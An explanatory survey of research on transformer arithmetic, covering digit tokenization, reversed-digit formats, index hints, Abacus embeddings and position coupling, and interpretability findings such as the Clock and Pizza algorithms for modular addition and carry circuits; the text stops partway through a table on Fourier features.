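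Hugging Face ran a version of this experiment in 2024. It trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 120 billion tokens, and adjusted the number of layers to make up for differences in vocabulary size. The test covered all four operations, on whole numbers and decimals. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Digits | BPE | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Single-digit |
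|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Right-to-left chunking beat left-to-right chunking at every length and for every operation except multiplication, but the gains were only two to four points. A three-point gain appeared even for one-digit problems, where whole numbers have the same tokens under both schemes, so alignment can't explain all of the improvement. From three digits up, single-digit tokens did more than twice as well as either grouping, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for aligned tokens. Right-to-left chunking therefore seems to improve three-digit tokens without justifying their use for arithmetic.

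Grouping digits from the right seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 different tokenizers. The tokenizer with right-to-left groups lined up perfectly with place values, and its model scored in the middle of the range on a test of English grammar. Meister tested word problems and coding but not bare sums, and most differences between similar tokenizers were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same training.

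Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is harder if the change goes beyond regrouping. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (2026) tested controlled digit chunking added by distillation, in which a model with the new tokenizer learns to imitate one with the old. The chunking did not beat ordinary BPE at combining arithmetic with general language ability. Llama 3 adapted to right-to-left groups without training, probably because it already had a vector for every token involved.

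Some developers have since built right-to-left chunking into new tokenizers. *SuperBPE* (2025) keeps the usual groups of three and changes only the end from which they are counted. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's finding about aligned groups as the reason for using the scheme in Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee. The search pattern the developers first used to find the groups took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits, so they capped each string at 510 digits and split it in stages.

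## What do reversed digits, index hints and Abacus embeddings repair?

Even with right-to-left chunking, a model has to write the first digit of an answer before the columns that could send a carry there. In 2023 and 2024, several groups tried more drastic changes, reversing the digits or labeling each one with its column. They mostly used small models with single-digit tokens, trained on little except arithmetic. They were mainly interested in length generalization, meaning success on numbers longer than any in the training data.

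### Writing the units digit first

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models to write the answer to a sum backwards, so that 128 + 367 = 495 becomes 128 + 367 = 594. This should help because adding from the units upwards requires only the current column's two digits and the incoming carry at each step, rather than every digit of both addends. Later studies often reverse the addends too.

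The reversed format doesn't include the carries, but a model can work out each one from the previous column. That column's two digits are enough unless they add up to exactly 9. In that case the model can check the answer digit it has just written, which is 0 if the column received a carry and passed one on, and 9 if it didn't. In 4567 + 5433, the units give 0 and a carry. The tens digits add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0, so the hundreds get a carry as well. A model that writes the answer in reverse, as 00001, therefore never has to look back more than one column.

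The models had about 10.6 million parameters and learned to add numbers of up to three digits. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 87.18 percent in the ordinary format and 99.97 percent in the reversed one. With the reversed format, about 2,500 examples were enough for near-perfect addition.

Lee and colleagues found that their models still did badly on numbers longer than those they had trained on, and even on numbers of a length left out from the middle of the training range. If a model has already learned from ordinary text, further training in the reversed format can also interfere with what it learned from sums in the usual order.

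Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, tried reversal on multiplication, where it turned out to be only part of what the models needed. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits. In some runs they also padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length, so that 1001 became 01001. These are the percentages of correct answers:

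| Format | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67 | 8 | 1 |
| Padded | 86 | 73 | 59 |
| Reversed product | 100 | 28 | 2 |
| Padded, with reversed product | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Padding puts the units, the tens and so on at the same token positions in every problem. Without it, reversing the digits hardly helped on the longest numbers, presumably because the model still had trouble finding the right digits to combine. With both padding and reversal, a model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits multiplied two 12-digit numbers almost perfectly and got 84 percent of 15-digit problems right, without writing out any steps.

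Fixed positions don't help with longer numbers, though. In a three-digit sum, the leading digits of the two addends are always the first and fifth tokens, so the easiest rule to learn is to add the tokens in those positions. That rule fails when the numbers have four digits. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning it by inserting random spaces into addition problems with written-out steps. For a model trained on sums of up to ten digits, this raised accuracy on 11-digit sums from 0 to 99 percent, but accuracy on 12-digit sums reached only 9 percent.

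Both groups justified reversal by the way the calculation works, and Lee and colleagues also pointed to how people add on paper. Both cite an interpretability study by Hanna and colleagues of how GPT-2 decides whether one number is greater than another, but only in their surveys of related work, and neither gives it as a reason for reversing the digits.

### Labels for the columns

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, put the column labels into the text itself. Their "index hints" are letters that mark the column of the digit that follows. With the digits reversed, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes:

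a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9

The hints fit a theory about which tasks transformers can learn to do at any length. Hattie Zhou and colleagues defined RASP-L, a restricted programming language whose operations should be easy for a transformer to learn. They conjectured that a transformer will probably work on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at all lengths and the training data are varied enough to rule out shortcuts. Ordinary addition fails the first condition because it requires arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the problem and counting from there to the right digit. RASP-L forbids such operations, on the grounds that a model that learns them on 20 tokens is unlikely to get them right on 50.

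With hints, the program can match letters instead of counting:

1. At each digit of the second number, it finds the first earlier copy of that digit's letter, takes the digit after it, and adds the two. In the example this gives 7 for a, 13 for b and 8 for c.
2. In the answer, after writing a letter, it finds the same letter in the second number and retrieves the sum stored there.
3. It adds any carry from the previous column and writes the last digit of the result. Column b gives 3 and a carry, so column c gives 8 + 1 = 9.
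4. It writes the next letter and repeats.

The experiments used six-layer models and 20 runs for each setting. Without hints, the models did no better than chance on problems only five tokens longer than those in training. With hints, they could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards.

Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so the researchers also tested sums like 381 + 619 = 1000, where a carry passes through every column. Most of the models that wrote reversed answers solved such 50-digit sums perfectly once their training included numbers of more than 40 digits, while the models that wrote answers in the usual order failed completely. So index hints make the columns easy to find but don't make a long chain of carries easier to calculate. Models that wrote answers in the usual order succeeded on these sums when the training data included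 long chains as often as short ones, so reversal makes carrying much easier to learn but isn't necessary.

### Did induction heads lead to index hints?

The lookup in this program is modeled on the one that induction heads perform. Hattie Zhou and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads, and their addition program calls a function named "induct", which imitates those heads, on the hints. They present the hints as a way for a transformer to find digits with this kind of lookup. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team at Google DeepMind, explains the hints in the same way.

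The dates, the citation and the stated motive therefore suggest that interpretability influenced this fix. Among the other methods covered so far, only the early digit tokenizers, which followed the probing of number vectors, have equally strong evidence of such influence. But the borrowed finding concerns how transformers copy text, and discovering it didn't require examining the internals of a model doing addition. Hattie Zhou and colleagues also distinguished their work from mechanistic interpretability. They tried to predict from the task whether a model would succeed, judged the models by their outputs, and left open whether the trained networks resembled the program.

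The idea would probably have appeared anyway. The same paper acknowledges that earlier researchers had put position markers in the text. Among them were Nogueira and colleagues, whose place-value labels date from February 2021, before Anthropic published its work on induction heads. Hattie Zhou and colleagues say the earlier work lacked a framework for understanding why such tricks help. The work on induction heads had a small but real influence, since it supplied part of the explanation and perhaps encouraged a neater version of the format.

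### The same recipe with different luck

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits and index hints with two changes to the positional encoding. The first, FIRE, adjusts how strongly one token attends to another using a learned function of the distance between them, scaled to the length of the text. The second, randomized positions, gives tokens in training increasing position numbers with gaps between them, drawn from a range larger than any test will need, so that the model has already trained on large position numbers before it is given longer problems.

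The models had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs added 100-digit numbers, 2.5 times the training length, with more than 98 percent accuracy. Earlier studies had reached at most 1.5 times the training length. Without index hints, none of the positional encodings tested worked on numbers longer than those in training.

Ten runs with the same data in the same order, but different random starting weights, all reached almost zero training error and added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied enormously. The order of the training data also affected this accuracy, and a model of 268 million parameters was no more reliable. A developer therefore couldn't tell from performance on the trained lengths which runs would work on longer numbers.

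The errors suggest that the main difficulty is finding which digits belong in the same column. Models trained on 10-digit sums often failed on 11-digit sums by adding digits next to the correct ones. Whether a carry was involved made no clear difference. The researchers rewrote the problem with the two digits of each column side by side, which should have made misalignment impossible. This didn't help, because the model then confused neighbouring positions in the answer.

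Longer training examples helped out of proportion to their length:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added successfully |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

### How Abacus embeddings work

Index hints also double the length of the answer, and the model has to predict each letter as well as each digit. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved the labels out of the text and into the positional encoding. Their Abacus embeddings work as follows:

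1. Write every number with the units digit first.
2. Count the digits of each number from its own start. Symbols such as + and = get 0.
3. In training, start the count at a random value from 1 to 100 instead of at 1. All the numbers in a training batch share this offset.
4. Look up a learned vector for each index and add it to the digit's token vector.
5. In testing, always start the count at 1.

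For 576 + 361 = 937, the indices look like this:

| Token | 6 | 7 | 5 | + | 1 | 6 | 3 | = | 7 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus index in testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Abacus index in training, offset 41 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 0 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 0 | 41 | 42 | 43 |

The units digits 6, 1 and 7 all receive the same vector, so an attention head can find a digit's partner by matching indices. This requires the digits to be in reversed order. In 8302 + 57 as usually written, the 8 and the 5 would both get index 1, although the 8 stands for thousands and the 5 for tens. When each number is reversed, the 2 and the 7 get index 1, and both are units digits.

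The random offset lets the model train on indices beyond the length of its training numbers. If the count always started at 1, training on 20-digit numbers would leave the vectors for later indices almost untouched, and the model would first use them in the test. With offsets up to 100, training covers indices up to about 120. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the model still can't handle digits beyond the indices it has trained on, so longer numbers need a larger range of offsets.

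They explain that they chose this design because standard transformers had struggled to learn long addition in earlier studies and in their own first experiments, even with reversed digits and millions of examples. They also observed that people adding on paper begin by lining up the columns, and guessed that lining up was harder for the models than adding. They adapted the random offset from randomized positions. Their paper cites the induction-head study once, in a list of works on index characters, but its argument doesn't use any findings about how a trained model adds.

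Nogueira and colleagues had already reported in an appendix in 2021 that small transformers with the original positional encoding failed to learn addition effectively, and they designed a special embedding for the task.

### What Abacus embeddings achieved

McLeish and colleagues trained their models on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, each for one day on a single graphics card. They tested the models on numbers of up to 100 digits, including pairs of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. They averaged three runs, whereas Yongchao Zhou and colleagues had taken the best of ten.

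On problems beyond the training lengths, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9 percent. Two changes to the architecture raised this to 99.1 percent, removing 87 percent of the remaining errors. The first, input injection, adds the original input vectors again before each layer, and it cut the errors by about half on its own. The second, looping, runs the same layers more than once. The best model with a total depth of 16 had eight layers that each ran twice.

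The models could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the longest in training. The earlier factor was 2.5, and the new result is also more repeatable, but the factor of six needs careful interpretation. The designers of a model with Abacus embeddings label the columns in advance, so the model doesn't discover place value from examples, and the offsets have already made it familiar with indices up to about 120. It still has to apply the same procedure to many more columns than it has seen in one problem, which earlier models mostly failed to do.

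Other tasks give a better idea of what the embeddings repair:

- **Subtraction.** Models trained on an even mix of addition and subtraction learned to do both on much longer numbers.
- **Multiplication.** Looped models with Abacus embeddings came close to perfect accuracy on products of numbers with up to 15 digits, better than Shen and colleagues' models and without padding. These were lengths that occurred in training, however. Training also took eight times as much computation as for addition.
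- **Sorting.** The models learned to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each, and the results on larger problems were mixed.

For sorting, these are the percentages of lists in exactly the right order:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.32 | 68.63 | 67.28 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.35 | 9.67 | 21.11 |
| Both longer numbers and longer lists | 3.73 | 2.65 | 4.48 |

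Abacus embeddings improved results when the numbers got longer but made them worse when the lists of numbers got longer. This makes sense because the embeddings mark a digit's place within its number but not the number's place in the list. They fix the alignment of digits, but a task whose input can also grow in another way, such as a longer list, needs something else as well.

A language model also has to process ordinary words, so it can't rely on Abacus indices alone. Most open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Adding Abacus embeddings to RoPE improved accuracy on longer sums, and adding them to FIRE helped far more. But McLeish and colleagues tested these combinations only on arithmetic, and they name the lack of natural-language training as the main limitation of their study.

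### Position coupling and digit counts

Three groups arrived at nearly the same idea within about a month. Cho, Cha and colleagues published *Position Coupling* (2024) in the same month as Abacus. In June, *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) proposed the similar principle that positions with the same role should share the same positional vectors. This is good evidence that the fix didn't depend on any one discovery. The failures with longer numbers were already well known, and index hints had given researchers an inefficient solution to improve on.

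In position coupling, digits with the same place value share a position number. The addends stay in their written order, the answer is reversed, and zeros pad the addends to the same length and the answer to one digit more. For example, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. If the randomly chosen starting position for the addends is 6, the digits of each addend get positions 6, 7 and 8, and the digits of the answer get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8.

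Abacus embeddings apply the same rule to every number in a text. Position coupling replaces the ordinary positions, including those of the plus and equals signs, with a scheme that someone has to design for each task. Cho and colleagues designed a separate scheme for multiplying by a two-digit number. But with the addition scheme, single-layer models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95 percent.

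| Method | Where the column label goes | Training | Success up to | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE (Yongchao Zhou and colleagues) | Extra tokens in the text | 40 digits | 100 digits | Best of 10 |
| Abacus (McLeish and colleagues) | A vector added to each digit | 20 digits | 120 digits | Mean of 3 |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | A shared position number | 30 digits | 200 digits | Median of 8 |

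Cho and colleagues also proved that a transformer with coupled positions, one layer and two attention heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. The attention patterns they found in a trained model closely resembled those in their proof. This is evidence from inside a network about how it adds, but it came after coupled positions were designed and served to confirm the design.

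In their experiments, accuracy was similar with one to five layers and slightly worse with six. Deeper networks can represent the simple solution just as well, so the researchers suspect that these networks learn shortcuts that work only on the trained lengths. This could be a problem for practical language models, which have dozens of layers.

NumeroLogic, another proposal from 2024, is a much smaller change. It writes the number of digits before each number, so that 42 becomes {2:42}. The model can then tell what each digit stands for from the first digit onwards, with no reversal and no change to its architecture. NumeroLogic was also meant to help with place value. It doesn't remove the difficulty with carries, as reversed digits do, because the digits of the answer still come in the usual order. The model even has to predict the length of the answer before it writes any digits. For 4567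 + 5433, which is 10000, it has to follow the whole chain of carries just to write the length, 5.

### Later tests and their limits

Work since Abacus mostly supports the diagnosis that models fail at finding digits by position. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) argues that transformers are bad at retrieving an item by its place in the text and much better at retrieving it by its content. Adding "mnemonics", markers that a model can search for, let models learn addition and parity (whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones) in a way that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The markers were a test of the explanation rather than a practical fix, and in hindsight the same could be said of index hints.

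Column labels don't change the model's fixed number of layers, and other researchers have tried to let the amount of computation grow with the problem. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) repeats the same layers more times for harder problems, and did better than its baselines on addition, parity and copying. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) has the model write out its work in steps that imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. With a suitable positional encoding, this worked for addition and had some success on multiplications longer than those in training. The researchers believed the multiplication result was a first.

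*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers at a time and tracked the error on each digit of the answer during training. A person would probably master the units first and work upwards, since each column depends on the carry from the one before. The models learned the digits in a different order, even when they wrote the answer in reverse. This doesn't contradict the gains that Lee and colleagues measured, because reversal could make the task easier without making a model learn it in human order. But it weakens the case for the designers' view that reversal works by leading the model through the schoolbook method.

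Nearly all these results come from small models trained for one kind of problem, and it is uncertain how much of the theory applies to models pretrained on internet text. *Born a Transformer* (2025) examined that question for copying and retrieving text, but not for addition. Bie and colleagues found misaligned columns in recent models' answers to addition problems, which suggests that these models still have difficulty aligning digits.

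## How can a small network add by rotating around a circle?

While engineers were reversing digits and labeling columns, interpretability researchers were analyzing even smaller networks to see how they add. They made the most progress with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p. For example, 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12, and 7 + 8 is 5 modulo 10. Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit, which is what each column of an ordinary sum needs, apart from the carry.

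### Adding angles

If the numbers 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding angles therefore does modular addition, with no separate step for wrapping around.

A network stores a number as a vector, so it would hold the coordinates of the point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. Adding the vectors for two numbers doesn't add their angles. To get the coordinates for a + b, the network has to multiply:

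cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 7 and 8, the first line gives (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1 and the second gives 0, which is the point at 180 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This step is easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer, so the output weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

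Unfortunately, the wrong answers next to it on the circle do almost as well. For 7 + 8 modulo 10, both 4 and 6 score 0.81. Modulo 113, the runners-up score more than 0.998. The remedy is to use several circles with different step sizes, w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 3, each step modulo 10 is 108 degrees, so 4 and 6 are no longer next to 5. These are the scores for 7 + 8:

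| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 3 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each circle gives high scores to some wrong answers, but these differ from circle to circle, so only the right answer scores well on every circle. A handful of circles is enough even for large moduli. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies (one per circle) needed for the right answer to score clearly above the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed that trend.

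### How researchers found the Clock

Interest in modular addition began with a puzzle called grokking. A small transformer can quickly memorize its training sums, fail on all others for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the vectors that represented numbers in a transformer learning to add modulo 53, using the two directions in which the vectors varied most. The plot showed no visible pattern early in training, but the numbers had formed a circle by the time the model reached perfect accuracy on new sums.

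An orderly arrangement of the number vectors helps a simpler network, which adds the two vectors and passes the result to an MLP. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same total as those for 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. But the circle alone isn't enough to tell what calculation a transformer does with it.

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum described that calculation in a blog post the same year. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their main model was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. Every number from 0 to 112 had its own token, and the training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

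The model had learned the procedure above, now usually called the Clock algorithm. Its number vectors put each number on several circles, and its later parts used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers computed the products. Attention can multiply because it scales what it copies from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. The output weights then compared the result with every possible answer. A formula made of five cosine waves explained 95 percent of the variation in the model's scores.

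Ablations confirmed that the model depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the model's errors much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 percent, so the rest was apparently noise. Removing the sine and cosine directions for the five frequencies from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among all 113 answers.

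Once they knew which frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and track when the model began to use them. They found three phases:

1. **Memorization, up to about 1,400 passes through the data.** The model learned its training sums without using the five frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation, up to about 9,400 passes.** Removing the frequencies hurt the model more and more, even on sums that it had already memorized. Its performance on new sums still looked flat.
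3. **Cleanup, up to about 14,000 passes.** Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new sums shot up.

The sudden jump therefore came after the model had gradually built the Clock. Memorized answers had been drowning it out.

### A solution written by hand

In the same month, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) showed that such a solution can be built without training, by giving a formula for all the weights of a two-layer network with no attention. Each neuron adds two cosine waves, one for each input, and squares the sum. The square of cos x + cos y contains 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), so squaring supplies the multiplication that the Clock needs.

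Squaring also produces several unwanted waves. Gromov gave each neuron's waves random starting points, or phases, so that the unwanted waves cancel out over many neurons. The phases of a neuron's two input waves must add up to the phase of its output wave. This constraint keeps the useful waves in step, so they reinforce each other at the right answer. Wider networks cancel the unwanted waves better and are more accurate. Ordinary training produced weights that obeyed nearly the same constraint, with phases better tuned than random ones.

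The networks trained by Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without weight decay or something similar, but Gromov's did. The architectures and loss functions differed, so both results can be correct, but grokking doesn't always require weight decay.

Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer learned to turn this operation into addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitably chosen number, so the model can multiply these numbers by adding their exponents on a circle.

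### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The version with ordinary attention used the Clock. The other gave every token the same attention weight, so its attention couldn't multiply, and it learned a different way to add.

This network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In addition modulo 10, the pairs 7 and 8, 6 and 9, 2 and 3, and 1 and 4 all sum to 5. The averages for the first two pairs lie straight below the center of the circle, and the averages for the other two lie straight above it. The averages for each sum fall on a single line through the center, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the average. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

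The average has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so its angle is half the one the network needs, and it may be on either side of the center. Absolute values deal with both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The neurons in these networks output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a pair of them can compute an absolute value. Multiplying two inputs is much harder for them.

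The final scores differ by one factor:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza network's answer less certain the further apart a and b are on the circle, and the network fails when they are exactly opposite. For example, modulo 10, the averages for 0 and 5, 1 and 6, and 2 and 7 all lie at the center, although the sums are 5, 7 and 9. Using more circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The Clock network got every sum right with three.

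Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. When they varied the strength of attention between the two designs, the algorithm that networks tended to learn switched abruptly. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

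Many of their networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks are more alike than this suggests. They describe the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of a general scheme in which each neuron fires for a group of answers close together on its own circle, and the overlap between groups identifies the right answer.

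That account assumes that each neuron settles on a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how this can happen, with the random starting weights determining which frequency it is. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't guarantee it.

### Carrying in small transformers

None of these networks had to carry digits. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied ordinary addition of five-digit numbers in a model with one layer and three attention heads. Each digit was one token, and the model wrote the answer from left to right.

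The network works out each digit of the answer almost independently. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry. Another head checks whether the hundreds add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less. The third head checks whether the tens produce a carry. The MLP then combines the three results, probably by looking up one of 60 memorized combinations, though Quirke and Barez didn't test this part. Ablating the head that adds the digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

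This procedure uses only the two columns to the right of the digit being written, which is enough for most random sums but not for 445 + 555 = 1000. The hundreds and the tens both add up to 9, so the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units, which the model doesn't use when it writes that digit. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it.

A two-layer network can divide the work differently. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studied models that added three-digit numbers and produced all the digits of the answer at once. The first layer mostly added the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determined where a carry was needed, and the last MLP added the 1. With about 86 of that MLP's 128 neurons ablated, one model still got every sum without a carry right, but every sum with a carry was wrong by exactly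 the missing 1.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) shows how small models can handle long chains of carries while writing from left to right. The models give each column one of three labels: 1 if it produces a carry, 0 if it doesn't, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add up to 9. They then resolve each U using the label of the next column to the right. In 555 + 448, the labels from the hundreds down are U, U and 1. The units column produces a carry, so the tens column does too, and so does the hundreds column. The model can therefore start the answer, 1003, with the correct digit.

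Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. Of these, 27 could add, and some of the 27 could also subtract. All 27 contained the same set of components, although the heads that did each job varied. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The model retained 94 percent of its accuracy, but none when they kept a random 48 instead.

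Language models show some signs of a similar division of labor. Kruthoff found that ablating two attention heads in Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, cut its accuracy on four-digit sums from 87 to 30 percent. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that language models use largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and apparently handle carries elsewhere.

Most of this work identifies which parts of a model add two digits, but not how they do it. Those parts could use a Clock modulo 10 or memorize all 100 pairs. But Kruthoff noticed that the inputs formed a pentagon inside a model, which is what a circle that repeats every five digits would produce.

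### What could an engineer have used in 2023?

The Clock offered little help with fixing a language model. Modular addition with one token per number doesn't involve lining up digits or carrying, the difficulties that reversed digits and column labels address. The networks learned their number vectors from a few thousand sums, not from text, where numbers also appear as dates, prices and page numbers. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and was specific to small networks on one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on other mathematical operations, called Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported related features in pretrained models, but not until June 2024.

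The work on carrying was closer to the practical problem, but it came after the fixes. Lee and colleagues published their reversed format in July 2023, three months before Quirke and Barez described their circuit. Kruthoff later offered an explanation for "priming", a method Jelassi and colleagues had introduced in 2023 that adds a few longer sums to the training data. Kruthoff's models scored 10 to 15 percent on six-digit sums after training on three-digit ones, but adding 100 six-digit examples made them nearly perfect. He suspected the extra examples let the model reuse carrying components that it had formed early in training and would otherwise have lost.

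The designers of the main fixes from 2023 and 2024 gave reasons other than the Clock, though some of their papers may mention it in passing. The best evidence that studying a mechanism influenced a fix comes from Quirke and Barez's own line of research. After finding the failure on long carries, they suggested changing the training data or the architecture, and the 2024 study did both. Adding more long carries to the data sped up training, but neither that nor extra heads reduced the remaining error of a one-layer model. Using two layers with three heads each did reduce the error, and the mechanism helps explain why, since a second layer can combine the labels that the first has computed. But the failure was also visible in the models' answers, so the researchers could have found it without examining the network's internals, and they didn't claim that the repair would work in large models.

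Influence also ran the other way when Quirke and colleagues justified giving each digit its own token by citing Liu and Low's explanation of why LLaMA was good at arithmetic.

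## Do pretrained models add with Fourier features and helices?

The Clock suits modular addition, but ordinary sums don't wrap around. A circle with ten positions puts 8, 98 and 108 in the same place. In June 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that language models still use circles, along with features that track a number's rough size. Later work described this combination as a helix. There is now good causal evidence that several pretrained models rely on periodic features when they add. It is much less certain that they add by rotation, because a shape can fit a model's activations very well without showing how the model calculates.

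### Rough size and exact value

Tianyi Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The sums were written as short questions, such as "Put together 15 and 93." Every answer fitted into one token, so the model never had to line up digits. It got 99.74 percent of new sums right.

The logit lens showed the answer forming gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the leading answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. The researchers also applied the unembedding step to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately, to see which answers that layer promoted. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 promoted all even numbers. Attention in layer 40 promoted numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or by 10. Most MLP layers also promoted numbers close to 108.

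A Fourier transform splits a pattern of scores like this into waves of different lengths. A few waves dominated: some long ones, and short ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Researchers use the term "Fourier features" for the parts of a representation that repeat in this way.

A simplified example shows why the model needs both kinds. Suppose that the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all peak at the right answer and have the same height:

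| Possible answer | 98 | 103 | 106 | 107 | 108 | 109 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
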